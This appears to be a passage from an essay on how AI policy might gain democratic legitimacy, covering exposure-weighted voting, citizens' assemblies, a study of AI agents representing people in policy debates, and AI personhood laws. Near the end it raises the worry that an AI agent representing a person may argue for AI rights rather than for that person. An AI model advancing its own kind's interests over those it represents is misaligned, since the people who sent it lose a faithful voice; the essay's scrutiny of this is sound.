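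Weighting votes by exposure makes no difference for the most extreme harms, such as human extinction, because everyone is exposed to them and so gets an equal vote.

The US and China lead in AI, so their rules matter most to other countries. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international to national rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The public in the two leading countries is therefore the least enthusiastic about giving foreigners a say, which makes the all-affected principle hard to put into practice through national elections.

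Weighted voting would also be hard to administer fairly, because someone has to set the weights and every group has a reason to describe itself as exposed to AI. Consultation is easier to defend. A government can require regulators to hear from truck drivers, illustrators or parents and to publish a response, while each citizen keeps one vote.

### Citizens' assemblies and AI stand-ins

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery, often about a hundred, to hear evidence, question experts and recommend a policy. Organizers usually balance the group by gender, age and region, and could also balance it by party or religiosity. An assembly avoids the problem of low public interest in AI, since members don't need to care about it beforehand. Unlike a poll, it also lets people with different fears hear each other's reasons.

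*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory behind such meetings to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that decisions should rest on the better argument instead of coercion or bargaining power. It also cites critics who object that real discussions carry over the inequalities of the surrounding society, so confident or high-status members have more influence. Seating equal numbers of women and men would not by itself give them equal time to speak.

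An assembly is also too small to represent small groups well. About 1% of the US respondents in Zheng and colleagues' study of religion and AI were Muslim, so an assembly of a hundred would include one Muslim or none. That person could raise a concern others had missed, but could hardly speak for a diverse religion. The millions who didn't attend have to take the members' word that the process was fair. Members who spend weeks learning about AI may also end up thinking less like the public they came from.

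Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work for Google DeepMind, propose using AI to include more people in policymaking. In their system, an AI agent interviews each person about an issue and then represents them in a discussion with other agents, while another AI drafts the policy. They first tested it on simulated people, whose life stories a language model had written to match the US population. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, the agents reached agreement at the earliest point the rules allowed.

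Real Americans don't agree that easily, so a simulation like this would hide the divides that make legitimacy difficult. The researchers then switched to a task that forced a choice, dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. In 5,947 discussions, simulated people got a final budget closer to their wishes when they told their agents to write more, to cooperate less or to state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence. None of these advantages depends on the quality of the person's reasons.

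They also tested the system on 746 people from Prolific. Each person took part in three processes: discussing a budget directly with four AI agents, having an agent do so for them, and being interviewed by an AI that wrote the budget alone.

| Satisfaction, 1 to 10 | Average |
|---|---|
| Taking part directly | 7.6 |
| Having an AI agent take part | 6.9 |
| Giving an interview to a single AI | 6.1 |

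Anthis and colleagues report that, on one of their questionnaires, AI agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. The share is 58% using the standardized effects from the direct comparison in the table (0.33 and 0.57), and 40% using ratings during the discussion. On fairness, agents closed 82% of the gap and did not differ significantly from direct participation.

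The test did not include an assembly of people, because even the direct discussion was with AI agents. When participants imagined discussing the issue with other humans, about half preferred that and about half preferred using an agent. People who already used AI or viewed it favorably were more satisfied with all three processes. Prolific attracts such people, so the wider public would probably be less satisfied. Gender made no significant difference, and conservatives were more satisfied than liberals.

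Anthis and colleagues see agents as most useful for technical topics and for decisions that rely on information companies or governments can't share. But secrecy would make the process harder to trust. People couldn't check whether their agents had used confidential documents well, and 80% of participants were already moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system. The researchers recommend using agents to supplement human participation, which seems right. Agents could help many people comment on a draft rule, but people who lose the argument have more reason to accept the result if they, or someone they chose, took part in making it.

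### Moral status without a vote

Every approach so far assumes that people agree on who belongs in the process, which they have to settle before the process can settle anything else. They disagree about whether AI systems could have moral status, and so about whether AI systems belong. If an AI system can suffer, the all-affected principle gives it a claim to have its interests heard. If it can't, hearing it would be pointless or would only add to the influence of the company that built it.

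The US states of Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) have already passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural world. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring anyone from marrying one.

A legal person can hold its own rights and duties under the law, for example by owning property or being a party to a lawsuit. This is different from having moral status. Corporations are legal persons even though they feel nothing, and cruelty laws protect dogs without making them legal persons. Idaho and Utah could likewise ban cruelty to AI systems without granting them legal personhood.

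There is a good argument for laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, whatever the systems feel. If a system could be a legal person, its owner might try to blame it for harm and leave the victims with nobody to collect from. A large majority told Dreksler and colleagues that an AI system with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. A law that keeps responsibility with people would frustrate that majority but would probably serve them better.

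Ohio's declaration about AI sentience is harder to defend. A legislature can decide who may own property, but it can't settle by vote whether a system is sentient, which is a question of fact. The public doesn't treat the question as settled either. In 2024, the median American thought sentient AI would more likely than not exist by 2100.

None of the four approaches handles this case well. Following the majority would let humans decide about beings whose work benefits them, and most Americans in the AIMS survey already agreed that AI should be subservient. AI researchers are much less opposed than the public to building systems with subjective experience, so deferring to them would shift the answer, but few of them are experts on consciousness. Weighting by exposure would give AI systems the most influence, which already assumes that they have moral status.

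Deliberation at least allows members to speak for those who are absent, as guardians do for young children. Letting AI agents do this would be risky. In one of Anthis and colleagues' simulated discussions, agents representing people proposed whistleblower protections for AI agents that report other agents' bad behavior. The paper presents this as a sensible safety rule, and it may be one, but the proposal also shows the conflict of interest. A person who sends an AI agent to a debate on AI rights can't easily know whether it is arguing for them or for systems like itself.

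Denying protection to systems that can suffer could harm enormous numbers of them, because companies can copy software cheaply. But granting rights to systems that feel nothing could make them harder to switch off, which would worry the 8 in 10 Americans who want the government to keep AI under human control. Since opinion is split and the facts may change, legislatures could write expiry dates into personhood laws, so that the people affected have to reconsider the question.
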